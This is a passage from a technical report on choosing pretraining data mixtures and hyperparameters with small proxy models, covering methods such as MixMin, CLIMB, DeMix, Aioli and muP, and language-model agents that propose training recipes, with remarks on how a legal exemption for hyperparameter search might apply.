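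*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem of choosing a mixture becomes convex as the class of models grows. This is plausible because the blend's loss on a token is −ln(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ), and the negative logarithm of a weighted sum is a convex function of the weights. If one expert gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. An equal blend gives the token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Convexity lets a program follow the slope downhill to the best weights without sampling thousands of mixtures.

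For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, MixMin added less than 0.2 percent to the compute and improved loss by 1 to 5 percent on four test sets. It was the only method that improved the mixture in every experiment Thudi and colleagues ran, and mixtures found with smaller models also helped larger ones.

Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, kept RegMix's regression but added the loss of the blended data expert models for each candidate mixture as an input. In experiments with models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, this worked significantly better than regressions that used only the domain weights. Adding text from the final tasks to the objective improved the results further.

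### Choosing trials in rounds

RegMix draws all its mixtures before it has any results, so many runs go to mixtures that turn out to be poor. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses mixtures in rounds instead. After each round, a regression predicts which mixtures will do best, and the next round samples more of those. The full version, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB Data Curation*, trains and evaluates 112 proxy models, and its regression predicts benchmark scores.

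CLIMB also automates the definition of domains, which people chose for DoReMi and RegMix. The Pile came with labeled sources, but most web text doesn't, so CLIMB groups documents with similar meaning into clusters and treats each cluster as a domain. The search still only picks shares for a fixed list of clusters.

*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIMB with RegMix on seven datasets of general text, code and mathematics. It ranked the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models against 96 models trained on random mixtures, then averaged the ranks across three kinds of task. Lower ranks are better. With 112 proxies trained on 2 billion tokens each, CLIMB's average rank was 34.67 and RegMix's was 38.00. With 56 proxies trained on 8 billion tokens each, the ranks were 27.67 and 28.00. Sampling in rounds, as CLIMB does, improved the average rank less than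 training half as many proxies on four times as many tokens each.

Bayesian optimization goes further and can revise its plan after every trial. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untried mixture a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. In one version, the program also picks the size of the model to train, weighing the compute a trial would use against what the result would reveal about the target. In the paper's largest experiments, this version trained almost only small models at first, then a mix of sizes, and finally mostly large ones.

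They tested the approach on models with 1 million to 7 billion parameters, in both pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers). In the largest experiments, it found the best mixture more than 500 percent faster than RegMix. *Data Mixture Optimization* describes a similar method that also chooses how many steps each trial runs, and tests it in a simulator built from 472 pretraining runs. The drawback of all such methods is that later trials have to wait for earlier results, while RegMix can run all its trials at once.

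Chen, Ouyang and colleagues describe choosing a data mixture as "a black-box hyperparameter optimization problem". That wording supports a literal reading of an exemption for hyperparameter search, under which choosing a mixture would be exempt.

### Merged models in place of proxy runs

Proxy runs use most of the compute in these searches. *Fast Data Mixture Optimization via Gradient Descent*, by Tan, Wu and colleagues, returns to a single proxy and, like DoReMi, adjusts the proxy's parameters and the mixture together. Two methods from 2026 instead build proxies by merging already-trained models.

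Merging means averaging the parameters themselves. Developers start from one base model with parameters θ₀ and train a copy on each domain, which gives θ₁ to θₙ. The proxy for a mixture with weights w₁ to wₙ is then

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

This takes almost no compute, so developers can test hundreds of mixtures for little more than the cost of running the benchmarks.

*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the average of the single-domain models resembles a model trained on the mixture. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on domain i at the starting point, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A short run on domain i moves the parameters by about −s·gᵢ, where s is the total step length. A run on the mixture moves them by about −s(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ). Averaging the separate models with the same weights gives the same result, except for smaller terms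 that arise because the gradients change as the parameters move. These terms grow with the distance moved, so Wang and colleagues keep the single-domain runs short.

They used the method for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers train on carefully selected data. Four expert runs of 5 billion tokens each replaced ten trial runs of 200 billion, which cut the search from 2 trillion tokens to 20 billion. In full runs on 12 other mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4, compared with 57.9 for a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand and used for an earlier flagship model. An adapted RegMix scored 58.1, and sampling in proportion to size scored 54.2.

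In the winning mixture, the search set the shares of mathematics, code, fine-tuning examples and web text, but people had set the shares within each of these groups. When the search set both levels, the score was 58.2, still slightly above that of the fully manual mixture.

DeMix, by Li and colleagues, applies model merging to pretraining. They trained seven component models on 30 billion tokens each and merged them into 112 proxies. The proxies' rank correlation with the reference models was 0.81, using compute equivalent to about 212 billion training tokens. Separately trained proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82, and reached only 0.53 with about as much compute as DeMix. Among the best quarter of the reference models, where the choice matters most, the correlation was only about 0.6 even for the better methods.

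With 224 merged proxies, DeMix's final mixture had an average rank of 24.00, ahead of CLIMB and RegMix with twice the token budget. Another doubling of the proxies worsened the rank to 27.67, which Li and colleagues attribute to fitting noise. Compared with equal shares, DeMix's mixture raised the average mathematics score from 9.62 to 15.76 percent and the code score from 18.34 to 22.49 percent, but lowered the general language score from 59.01 to 58.77 percent.

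### Causal modeling of the data pool

A RegMix regression applies to one collection of data. If developers add better code or remove poor web pages, the old results may no longer hold. *CausalMix* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for fine-tuning, aims to make the results reusable by describing the data as well as the mixture.

The study trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times. For each run, a program drew a pool of examples, measured its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and then chose a random mixture of five domains from that pool. The analysis uses double machine learning, a technique from economics. It predicts the mixture and the benchmark score from the pool's characteristics alone, then subtracts these predictions from the actual values. A second model relates the remaining differences in mixture to the remaining differences in score, which gives the effect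 of changing the mixture for a particular kind of pool. Because the mixtures were random, better pools could not be systematically paired with particular mixtures.

CausalMix's fitted model can recommend a mixture for new data without new proxy runs. Tang and colleagues tested this on an unfamiliar set of long worked solutions in mathematics and code, using a 4-billion-parameter model from a different series. CausalMix's mixture scored 66.66, compared with 63.80 for equal shares and 61.40 for RegMix.

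On the original data, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the version of CausalMix that searches many candidate mixtures scored 62.28 on the benchmarks used as the objective. Equal shares scored 60.02, and a simpler regression without the pool's characteristics scored 61.30. On benchmarks that the search had not used, equal shares scored 49.55, higher than CausalMix's 47.98 and the score of every other method in the comparison, including RegMix and DoReMi.

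## How well small-scale results carry over to large models

All methods that use proxies depend on some form of RegMix's rank invariance, the assumption that small and large models rank data mixtures in the same order. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this assumption as implicit in methods such as DoReMi.

The assumption that small-scale results carry over to large models is hard to check. A proper test requires training the large model on the options that the search rejected, and developers use proxies to avoid that expense. Most reported successes therefore consist of one good large model, with no record of how the alternatives would have done.

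### How often a small run picks the better data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that scored higher on ten multiple-choice tasks at a small size also scored higher at 1 billion parameters.

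Scores from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. By a rule of thumb, each small run took about 2 percent of the training compute of a large one. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Many of these were probably close calls, since the random seed alone could shift a 1-billion-parameter model's score by a couple of percentage points.

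Other errors come from crossovers, where one corpus leads at a small model size but falls behind at a larger one. A ranking at a single size cannot predict crossovers. Fitting a curve through results at several sizes could in principle predict them, but none of the eight versions of this method that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute.

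### Skills that small models barely have

The accuracy of these choices depends heavily on the task. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target model used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the choices were no better than chance unless the predictions came from partly trained versions of the target model.

Programming and mathematics are difficult because small models solve almost none of the problems, so nearly every corpus scores close to zero and the ranking is mostly noise. For programming, Magnusson and colleagues got better results by measuring the probability that the model gives to a correct solution. This captures progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, such as a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand. On the two programming benchmarks, it raised the share of correct choices between corpora from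 near chance to about 80 percent. It did not help with two mathematics benchmarks. There, small-model results could be used to predict which corpus would lead the large model to give correct answers a higher probability, but not which would lead it to solve more problems.

Li and colleagues, who developed the model-merging method DeMix, similarly argue that the searches in RegMix and CLIMB often fail on mathematics and code because tiny proxies are so much less capable than the target model. Their own measurements are more mixed. Proxies trained on 2 billion tokens each had a rank correlation with the 96 reference models of 0.85 for mathematics, 0.60 for code and only 0.12 for general language tasks, probably because the mixtures hardly differed on general language. Among the best quarter of the reference models, however, the correlation for mathematics was −0.20, so these proxies could separate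 poor mathematics mixtures from good ones but could not rank the good ones. With 12 billion tokens per proxy, that correlation rose to 0.97.

How small a proxy can be also depends on the objective. Belenki and colleagues trained proxies of several sizes on the same 55 mixtures. Proxies of every size ranked the mixtures well by loss on web pages, the kind of objective RegMix uses, but the quality of the ranking varied with the loss they wanted to minimize. They chose 280-million-parameter proxies for a 1-billion-parameter target.

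In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues scored models on 52 tasks and found that 1-million-parameter proxies had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter targets, compared with about 0.89 for proxies of 15 million parameters or more. RegMix's reported success with "1M" models may not contradict this, because the *Olmix* team found in RegMix's public code that the "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters. That size fits the 12.9 million entries in the model's vocabulary table.

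The best mixture can change with model size, so even a perfect ranking at one size may not hold at another. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge-rich text grows with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrink. The problem should be smaller when the two models are close in size. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues reused the mixture that MergeMix found for an 8-billion-parameter model, unchanged, on a 16-billion-parameter one, and it beat the manually tuned mixture.

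### Small domains in long runs

A short trial can mislead even if the proxy is as large as the target. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed web pages with WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. The number of times a run goes through WikiText is

passes = (tokens in the run × WikiText's share) / tokens in WikiText

If WikiText makes up 15 percent of the training mixture, a run of 3.74 billion tokens goes through it about 4.8 times. A trial one-sixteenth as long, with the same share, covers less than a third of it. The trial therefore can't show any harm from repetition, and its results favor too large a share of WikiText.

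For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture in the full run had 85 percent web pages, while the best mixture in the short trial had none. Using the short trial's mixture in the full run would have meant 32 passes through WikiText. The result was this extreme partly because the objective was loss on held-out WikiText alone.

The remedy is to cut every source to one-sixteenth of its size as well, which keeps the number of passes the same. A single short trial then came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. Using trials of four different lengths without the remedy reduced the error to about 1 point but took 94 percent of the target's token budget. The remedy increased the error for a 30-million-parameter model because the shrunken WikiText had too little distinct text for such a small model to learn from. The experiments used at most three sources and 3.8 billion tokens,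 far less than a commercial run.

*Olmix* limits repetition by capping each domain's weight at kN/R, where N is the number of tokens in the domain, R is the number the target run needs, and k is the largest number of passes allowed over the domain's data. The team set k to 4 and got the best results by leaving the proxies' mixtures uncapped and applying the cap only to the final mixture.

### Aioli: a comparison with equal shares

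Some failures of mixing methods have nothing to do with scale. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five methods with stratified sampling, which here gives every domain an equal share. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six sets of two, three or seven domains and measured average perplexity across the domains. In the first test, each method could use up to ten extra full-length runs on models of the same size, so no results had to carry over from small models to large ones.

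The methods included DoReMi and data mixing laws. Grid search tried about ten mixtures and kept the best. Skill-It measures in advance how training on one domain changes the loss on the others, and DoGE gives more weight to domains whose gradients point the same way as the overall loss gradient.

| Method | Extra runs | Sets on which it beat equal shares | Worst result against equal shares (perplexity points) |
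|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | 0.49 worse |
| Data mixing laws | 10 | 4 of 6 | 1.64 worse |
| Skill-It | one per domain | 5 of 6 | 0.55 worse |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | 6.90 worse |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.84 worse |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.20 better |

None of the five existing methods beat equal shares on every set. Chen, Hu and colleagues explain this with a formula that covers most of the methods. In each stage of training, the drop in loss on domain i is roughly

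Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₙpₙ

where pⱼ is the current share of domain j and Aᵢⱼ describes how much training on domain j helps with domain i. The formula fits real training runs well, but the methods fill in the values of A badly. DoReMi, for example, in effect counts only how much a domain helps with itself.

Aioli, their own method, measures these values during the target run, so it needs no proxy. It uses part of each stage for short stretches of training on text almost entirely from one domain, records how the loss on every domain changes, and solves for A. Suppose a stretch of code lowers the loss on code by 0.05 and on web pages by 0.01, while an equal stretch of web pages lowers the loss on code by 0.01 and on web pages by 0.03. The totals are 0.06 and 0.04, so Aioli raises the share of code for the rest of the stage. Compared with equal shares, Aioli lowered perplexity by a modest 0.27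 points on average, where perplexities ranged from 16 to 47.

A second test did involve transfer, from short runs to long ones. The existing methods had to learn their shares with half the compute of one full run. For grid search, that meant ten runs, each one-twentieth as long. On the seven-domain dataset, the shares learned with data mixing laws gave a perplexity of 37.7, far worse than the 26.4 from equal shares. When Aioli adjusted the learned shares after the opening steps, perplexity fell to 25.7. Aioli improved on the learned shares in 28 of 30 cases.

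Searching for a mixture may still help despite these results. DoReMi optimizes for the worst domain rather than the average, and RegMix was not in the main comparison. Ten runs may also be too few for seven domains, as Chen, Hu and colleagues themselves suspect. *Olmix* recommends at least three runs per domain plus three more, which would be 24 for seven domains. With about that many runs per domain, its 1-billion-parameter models did roughly 12 percent better on downstream tasks than models trained on data mixed in proportion to domain size.

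### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

At many companies, one team chooses the data using small models, and another then tunes the large model's settings to suit that data. Data teams usually train all their small models with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, since the large model's settings will be tuned to its data.

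Researchers tested 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs. In one comparison, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The model trained on the original dataset performed better at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results when the rate was slightly higher.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If the learning rate is η, the change in test loss is approximately

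−ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. If one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 1, then at η = 0.01 the first lowers the loss by 0.0098 and the second by 0.0080. At η = 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.12 and the second by 0.14, so the ranking reverses.

Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. The proxies are worse models, but they rank the data better. With normal learning rates, the rank correlation with individually tuned larger models was below 0.75, but with very low ones it was above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. The researchers prove that the method works for a simple type of network. Their experiments go up to 1 billion parameters and don't repeat any text,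 so the repetition problem remains.

### Carrying the learning rate from small to large

A low learning rate helps choose data, but the large model still needs its own good learning rate. The best rate changes with width, the number of values each layer passes to the next.

Each unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, where n is the width. At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up in proportion to n. With AdamW and similar optimizers, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so the unit's output changes by about η × n. Going from a width of 256 to 8,192 makes that change 32 times larger, so a learning rate that worked for the narrow model may make training unstable in the wide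 one.

Maximal update parametrization (muP) corrects for this. It divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width, which keeps the change in output about the same at every size. It also rescales the output layer's starting weights and learning rate. Developers can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one, a procedure called hyperparameter transfer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a larger model that beat the published results of a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7 percent of the compute needed for pretraining.

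This extends proxy search from the data weights to much of the rest of the recipe. But *Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer, and warns that settings may not carry over to different data. The best learning rate also falls as runs get longer, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adds a cube-root rule for this, under which a run eight times as long uses half the learning rate.

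Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) went much further in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*. They added rules for the number of layers, the batch size and the length of training, and gave 13 types of model component their own settings. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, then used the results without further tuning in a run with about 600 times as much compute. At the small size, a model with one shared set of tuned values needed 2.3 times as much training to do equally well. In the large run, the component-by-component settings gave a 1.32-fold speedup, so much of the advantage was lost at the larger scale.

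Researchers disagree about why muP works and how far it scales. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, after which weight decay keeps the changes similar across widths. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared transfer based on muP with a formula fitted to smaller runs:

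learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

In the formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data lowers the learning rate by about 22 percent. Both the formula and muP use small runs to set the learning rate for the large one. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, did better on two broad knowledge exams with the formula than with muP.

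### Human judgment between the small run and the large one

The errors in transfer are partly reassuring for the policy question. Developers who know that a proxy may give misleading results have a reason to examine the search's choice, compare a few finalists at a larger size and overrule the search. *Olmix* builds some of this caution into its method by penalizing mixtures that stray far from the natural proportions. The penalty made the predicted loss worse but improved the 1-billion-parameter models. Unreliable transfer also limits what a more capable proposer could gain. An AI system that suggests better recipes but scores them on the same small runs will make many of the same wrong choices.

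The human checks are a weak reason to exempt the whole field, because they depend on a technical weakness that researchers are working to remove. muP removes the need to try out learning rates on the full-size model. Wang, Wu and colleagues think that data and settings should eventually be optimized jointly, which would end the handover between teams. Aioli changes the mixture while the large model trains, so nobody can approve a finished mixture beforehand. Developers could call all of this hyperparameter search or hyperparameter transfer, so an exemption that uses those terms would still apply after the human checks had gone.

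A ban without an exemption would also cause problems. The code for muP is a free software package built around a rule for dividing the learning rate by the width. If the law treated such rules as AI improving AI, developers would have to guess the settings of large models or tune them at full size. This would hurt universities and small companies most, because they can least afford the extra runs.

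## Language-model agents that write the training recipe

DoReMi proposes data mixtures with an exponential formula, and RegMix uses a regression. In 2026 several research groups used a language model to make the proposals instead. The rest of the search changed little. Most of these systems still test proposals on small models, rate them by a fixed score, and transfer the results to a larger model.

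A language model can write a procedure that nobody listed as an option, and it brings general knowledge of machine learning from its own training. A regression over domain weights can only return domain weights, and it uses only the results of earlier trials. How much the language model's advantages help depends on what developers let it change, which can range from picking an option on a list to rewriting the whole training script.

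### AutoLLMResearch: choosing from a list

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose settings for experiments so expensive that researchers can afford only a few. The agent receives a description of the task, the permitted options, the number of trials left and the best settings from cheaper experiments. In each of one to five trials, it reasons in writing, picks one option and receives a score. It cannot write training code or add options.

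Guo and colleagues compiled a table of results from past experiments that had taken more than a million GPU-hours. The search trains no new models because a program looks up the result of each choice in this table within seconds. The table covers four tasks: architecture, learning rate and batch size, reinforcement learning settings, and data mixtures. In the mixture task, the agent chooses among 256 ready-made mixtures of fine-tuning data from the ADMIRE-BayesOpt project. The agent learned from results for 3-billion-parameter models and was tested on results for 7-billion-parameter models.

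The agents were versions of the open model Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate successful searches. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for low regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one:

regret = (best possible score − score found) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

A regret of 0 means the agent found the best option, and 1 means it found the worst. The reward counted every trial in a search, so a search with one lucky choice and several poor ones received little reward.

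Averaged over the four tasks, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model had a regret of 0.247. Imitation alone lowered this to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and the two together to 0.035. The trained agents also had lower regret than random search, three older methods that learn from past experiments, and much larger models that worked from a prompt, including GPT-5. On architectures and data mixtures, all of these alternatives had a regret above 0.2.

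The agent's explanations are less convincing than its choices. In one example, it had to set the learning rate for a model with 537 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Runs with smaller models had worked best at 0.00195 with 268 million parameters and at 0.00069 with 429 million. The agent wrote that larger models need lower rates and that more tokens allow slightly higher ones, then chose 0.00195. This beat the untrained model's choice by 0.67 percent. But the first rule implies a rate below 0.00069, so the "slight" increase for more tokens would have to nearly triple it. The second rule also contradicts the formula of Zhou, Xing and colleagues, in which more data lowers the rate.

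Guo and colleagues present their system as a step toward recursive self-improvement because it lets language models help design larger ones. In the mixture task, an agent with at most 4 billion parameters chooses data for a model with 7 billion. But its search space is smaller than RegMix's, which includes every possible list of shares.

### AutoData: writing the program that selects documents

Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, had an agent write the program that selects pretraining documents. The pool was ClimbMix, an NVIDIA corpus of 553 million documents, and each program had to select 14.4 million of them, or 2.6 percent. It could use several facts about each document: its length, how varied its wording was, its topic and format, and its perplexity under a small reference model. The search was a loop:

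1. The agent reads a summary of earlier programs and their scores, and writes a new program.
2. The program selects documents from the pool.
3. Four copies of a 125-million-parameter proxy, which differ only in their random seeds, train on the same sample of 880,000 selected documents. Each run takes about ten minutes on one H100 graphics processor.
4. The proxies' scores go back to the agent.

People fixed the pool, the document features, the number of documents, the proxy's settings and the score. Meng and colleagues ran separate searches for two scores, bits per byte and CORE. Bits per byte is a form of loss that can be compared between models with different vocabularies. CORE is an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores about zero. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as agents, with 200 steps per search, and collected 1,200 programs. They describe the search as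 overnight, although 200 ten-minute steps run one after another would take about 33 hours.

The best program for bits per byte picks a third of the documents at random, to keep the selection broad. It scores the remaining candidates with a formula:

score = v + p × (v + 1)/2 + l + d

Here v is high for varied wording, p is high for text that the reference model predicts easily, l penalizes unusual lengths, and d penalizes unusual numbers of characters per token. Both v and p lie between −1 and 1. The factor (v + 1)/2 makes predictability count more when the wording is more varied. If p is 0.9, a page with v = 0.8 gains 0.81 from this term, while a page of repetitive boilerplate with v = −0.8 gains only 0.09. The program then adjusts the scores so that common topics and formats do not crowd out the rest, adds random noise, and keeps the highest-scoring document from each group of three.

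RegMix could not return such a rule. The choice of language model also affected the kinds of programs the search produced. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used topic labels in about 90 percent of the programs they wrote to improve bits per byte, while Gemini 3 Pro used them in 1 percent.

The measured gains were tiny. The table shows bits per byte for models trained on each selection, where lower is better.

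| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| AutoData, searched on bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, searched on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |

Meng and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over all baselines from 125 million to 897 million parameters, but that lead depends on taking the better of the two AutoData programs at each size. The program found by searching on bits per byte was slightly worse than random selection at 897 million parameters, and the one found by searching on CORE was worse at 125 million. At 1.3 billion, neither beat random selection. On CORE itself, the CORE program scored 0.273 at 1.3 billion parameters, against 0.261 for random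 selection, but none of the gains on CORE was statistically significant.

Random selection was an unusually hard baseline to beat because a random sample of ClimbMix keeps the mixture that the earlier CLIMB search had already tuned. The test text was also held out from ClimbMix, which probably favored selections that resemble the whole corpus. AutoData is therefore better evidence of what an agent can express than of how much better its data are.

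### Structured Recipe Optimization: building the search space

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent decide which options the search can choose from. The system, SRO, works on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The agent receives a pretrained model, a set of benchmarks, one graphics processor and a time limit, but no training data.

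Before the search begins, the agent looks for suitable datasets on the internet, inspects examples and converts the data to a common format. It proposes ways to combine the datasets and writes prompts for generating new ones. One method, Rewrite, turns existing exercises into new ones with fresh answers. Another, Correction, tests the latest model on questions from a separate source and turns its mistakes into corrected examples. In one run, a model answered 97 of 500 science questions wrongly, and Correction produced verified answers to 96 of those 97.

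The search then runs in rounds. A language model proposes several recipes from the available options, and a set of decision trees fitted to the earlier trials picks the most promising one. A fixed program uses that recipe to train a model, then tests it. Any new dataset that passes the checks becomes an option for later rounds, so the search space grows. In a run on programming problems, the first recipe scored 52.4 percent. Rewritten data raised this to 55.5, corrected data to 62.2, and reinforcement learning to 64.6.

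Liu, Tang and colleagues defined the kinds of component in a recipe, supplied written guidance and the ranges of the training settings, and locked the evaluation. The agent could not add a new kind of component. In that respect it had less freedom than AutoData's agent, which could write any selection rule in code. However, AutoData's agent could not bring in new text.

The main experiment covered six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and tool use, and science and health. Each run had 20 hours, which allowed only 8 to 17 trials. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an average of 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the better of two rival agent systems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the same model reached 45.3, barely above a rival's 45.1, and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 53.8, compared with 40.8 for a rival. The models' official post-trained versions,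 made by people with much larger budgets, scored 59.7 and 69.5.

Liu, Tang and colleagues also replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of SRO | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 45.3 | 53.8 |
| Random recipes in place of the language model's proposals | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| The language model's own confidence in place of the decision trees | 41.1 | 51.9 |
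| No prepared search space or fixed workflow | 34.5 | 40.3 |

Once the options existed, random proposals did almost as well as the language model's. Removing the prepared search space hurt performance most, but that version also lacked the fixed workflow, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from losing the agent's choice of data and how much from losing a reliable program to run it.

Another test compared SRO with ordinary tuning on data that people had chosen. On school mathematics, a search over eight training configurations with a fixed dataset, followed by a reinforcement learning stage, reached 55.7 percent for the smaller model and 74.8 percent for the larger. SRO reached 68.2 and 87.6 percent. Here, finding and making data raised scores more than adjusting the settings did. A rival agent system scored higher than SRO with the smaller model, at 79.1 percent.

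### Autoresearch: editing the training script

Karpathy's autoresearch lets an agent edit the whole training script. According to Garry's List, a commentary site, the system has three files. The first prepares the data, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the model, optimizer and training loop in about 630 lines of code, which the agent may edit freely. The third contains instructions written by a person. After each edit, the agent trains a small model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls, and otherwise restores the previous version.

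The model comes from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), an open program for training small chat models. Its public leaderboard ranks versions by how long eight processors take to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. In the two-day run with 700 trials, the agent worked on a 12-layer model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the agent's 20 successful changes also helped a 24-layer model and cut the leaderboard time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The previous leaderboard entry, which the leaderboard credits to two people, had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by switching to the ClimbMix dataset. That was more than twice the percentage reduction the agent achieved.

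Many of the agent's improvements were ordinary tuning. In a log of 83 experiments that Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 changes. It halved the batch size, used nine layers instead of eight, raised the learning rate for the token embeddings from 0.6 to 0.8 and lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls. A classical search could have tried all of these if someone had listed them as options. Other improvements were less likely to be listed. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session in which the agent noticed that one group of parameters had no regularization, a penalty that keeps values small. People had worked on the code for months without correcting this.

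The short trials also influenced the results, because a smaller batch fits more updates into five minutes. Halving the batch size was the largest single gain in the 10.5-hour session. On the leaderboard, where runs last hours, an earlier entry had cut the time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours by raising the batch size to a million tokens. Karpathy's rules for nanochat require a change to work for models of every depth, which should filter out some improvements that help only the small proxy.

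Researchers disagreed about how new this was. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that critics considered it little more than a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older automated searches for network designs were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. He expects every leading lab to use the method, with groups of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. He describes human contributions as optional.

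### Agents and classical search on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this disagreement on autoresearch in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms* (2026). They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, in five-minute trials, with three repetitions. A program extracted 14 settings from the training script, and people set the range for each. Some methods could change only these settings, while others had a language model edit the script itself.

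The main classical methods were TPE and CMA-ES. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization, models which values good trials have in common. CMA-ES draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution toward the better results. The table gives average bits per byte for the best model each method found. All methods started from about 0.991 bits per byte.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
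|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5 with 27B parameters | Whole script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5 with 27B parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

TPE and the code-editing Opus agent were effectively tied, since the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repetitions. Being able to edit code therefore gave no measurable advantage over a good search of 14 settings. Language models that could only choose values for those settings did poorly, and several did worse than random search. The Qwen model in the last row changed the settings very little between trials and hardly improved on its starting point. Two other language-model methods ran out of memory in 48 and 61 percent of their trials,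 although the prompt listed all the earlier failures. Random search ran out of memory about as often, while TPE did so in 11 percent of its trials.

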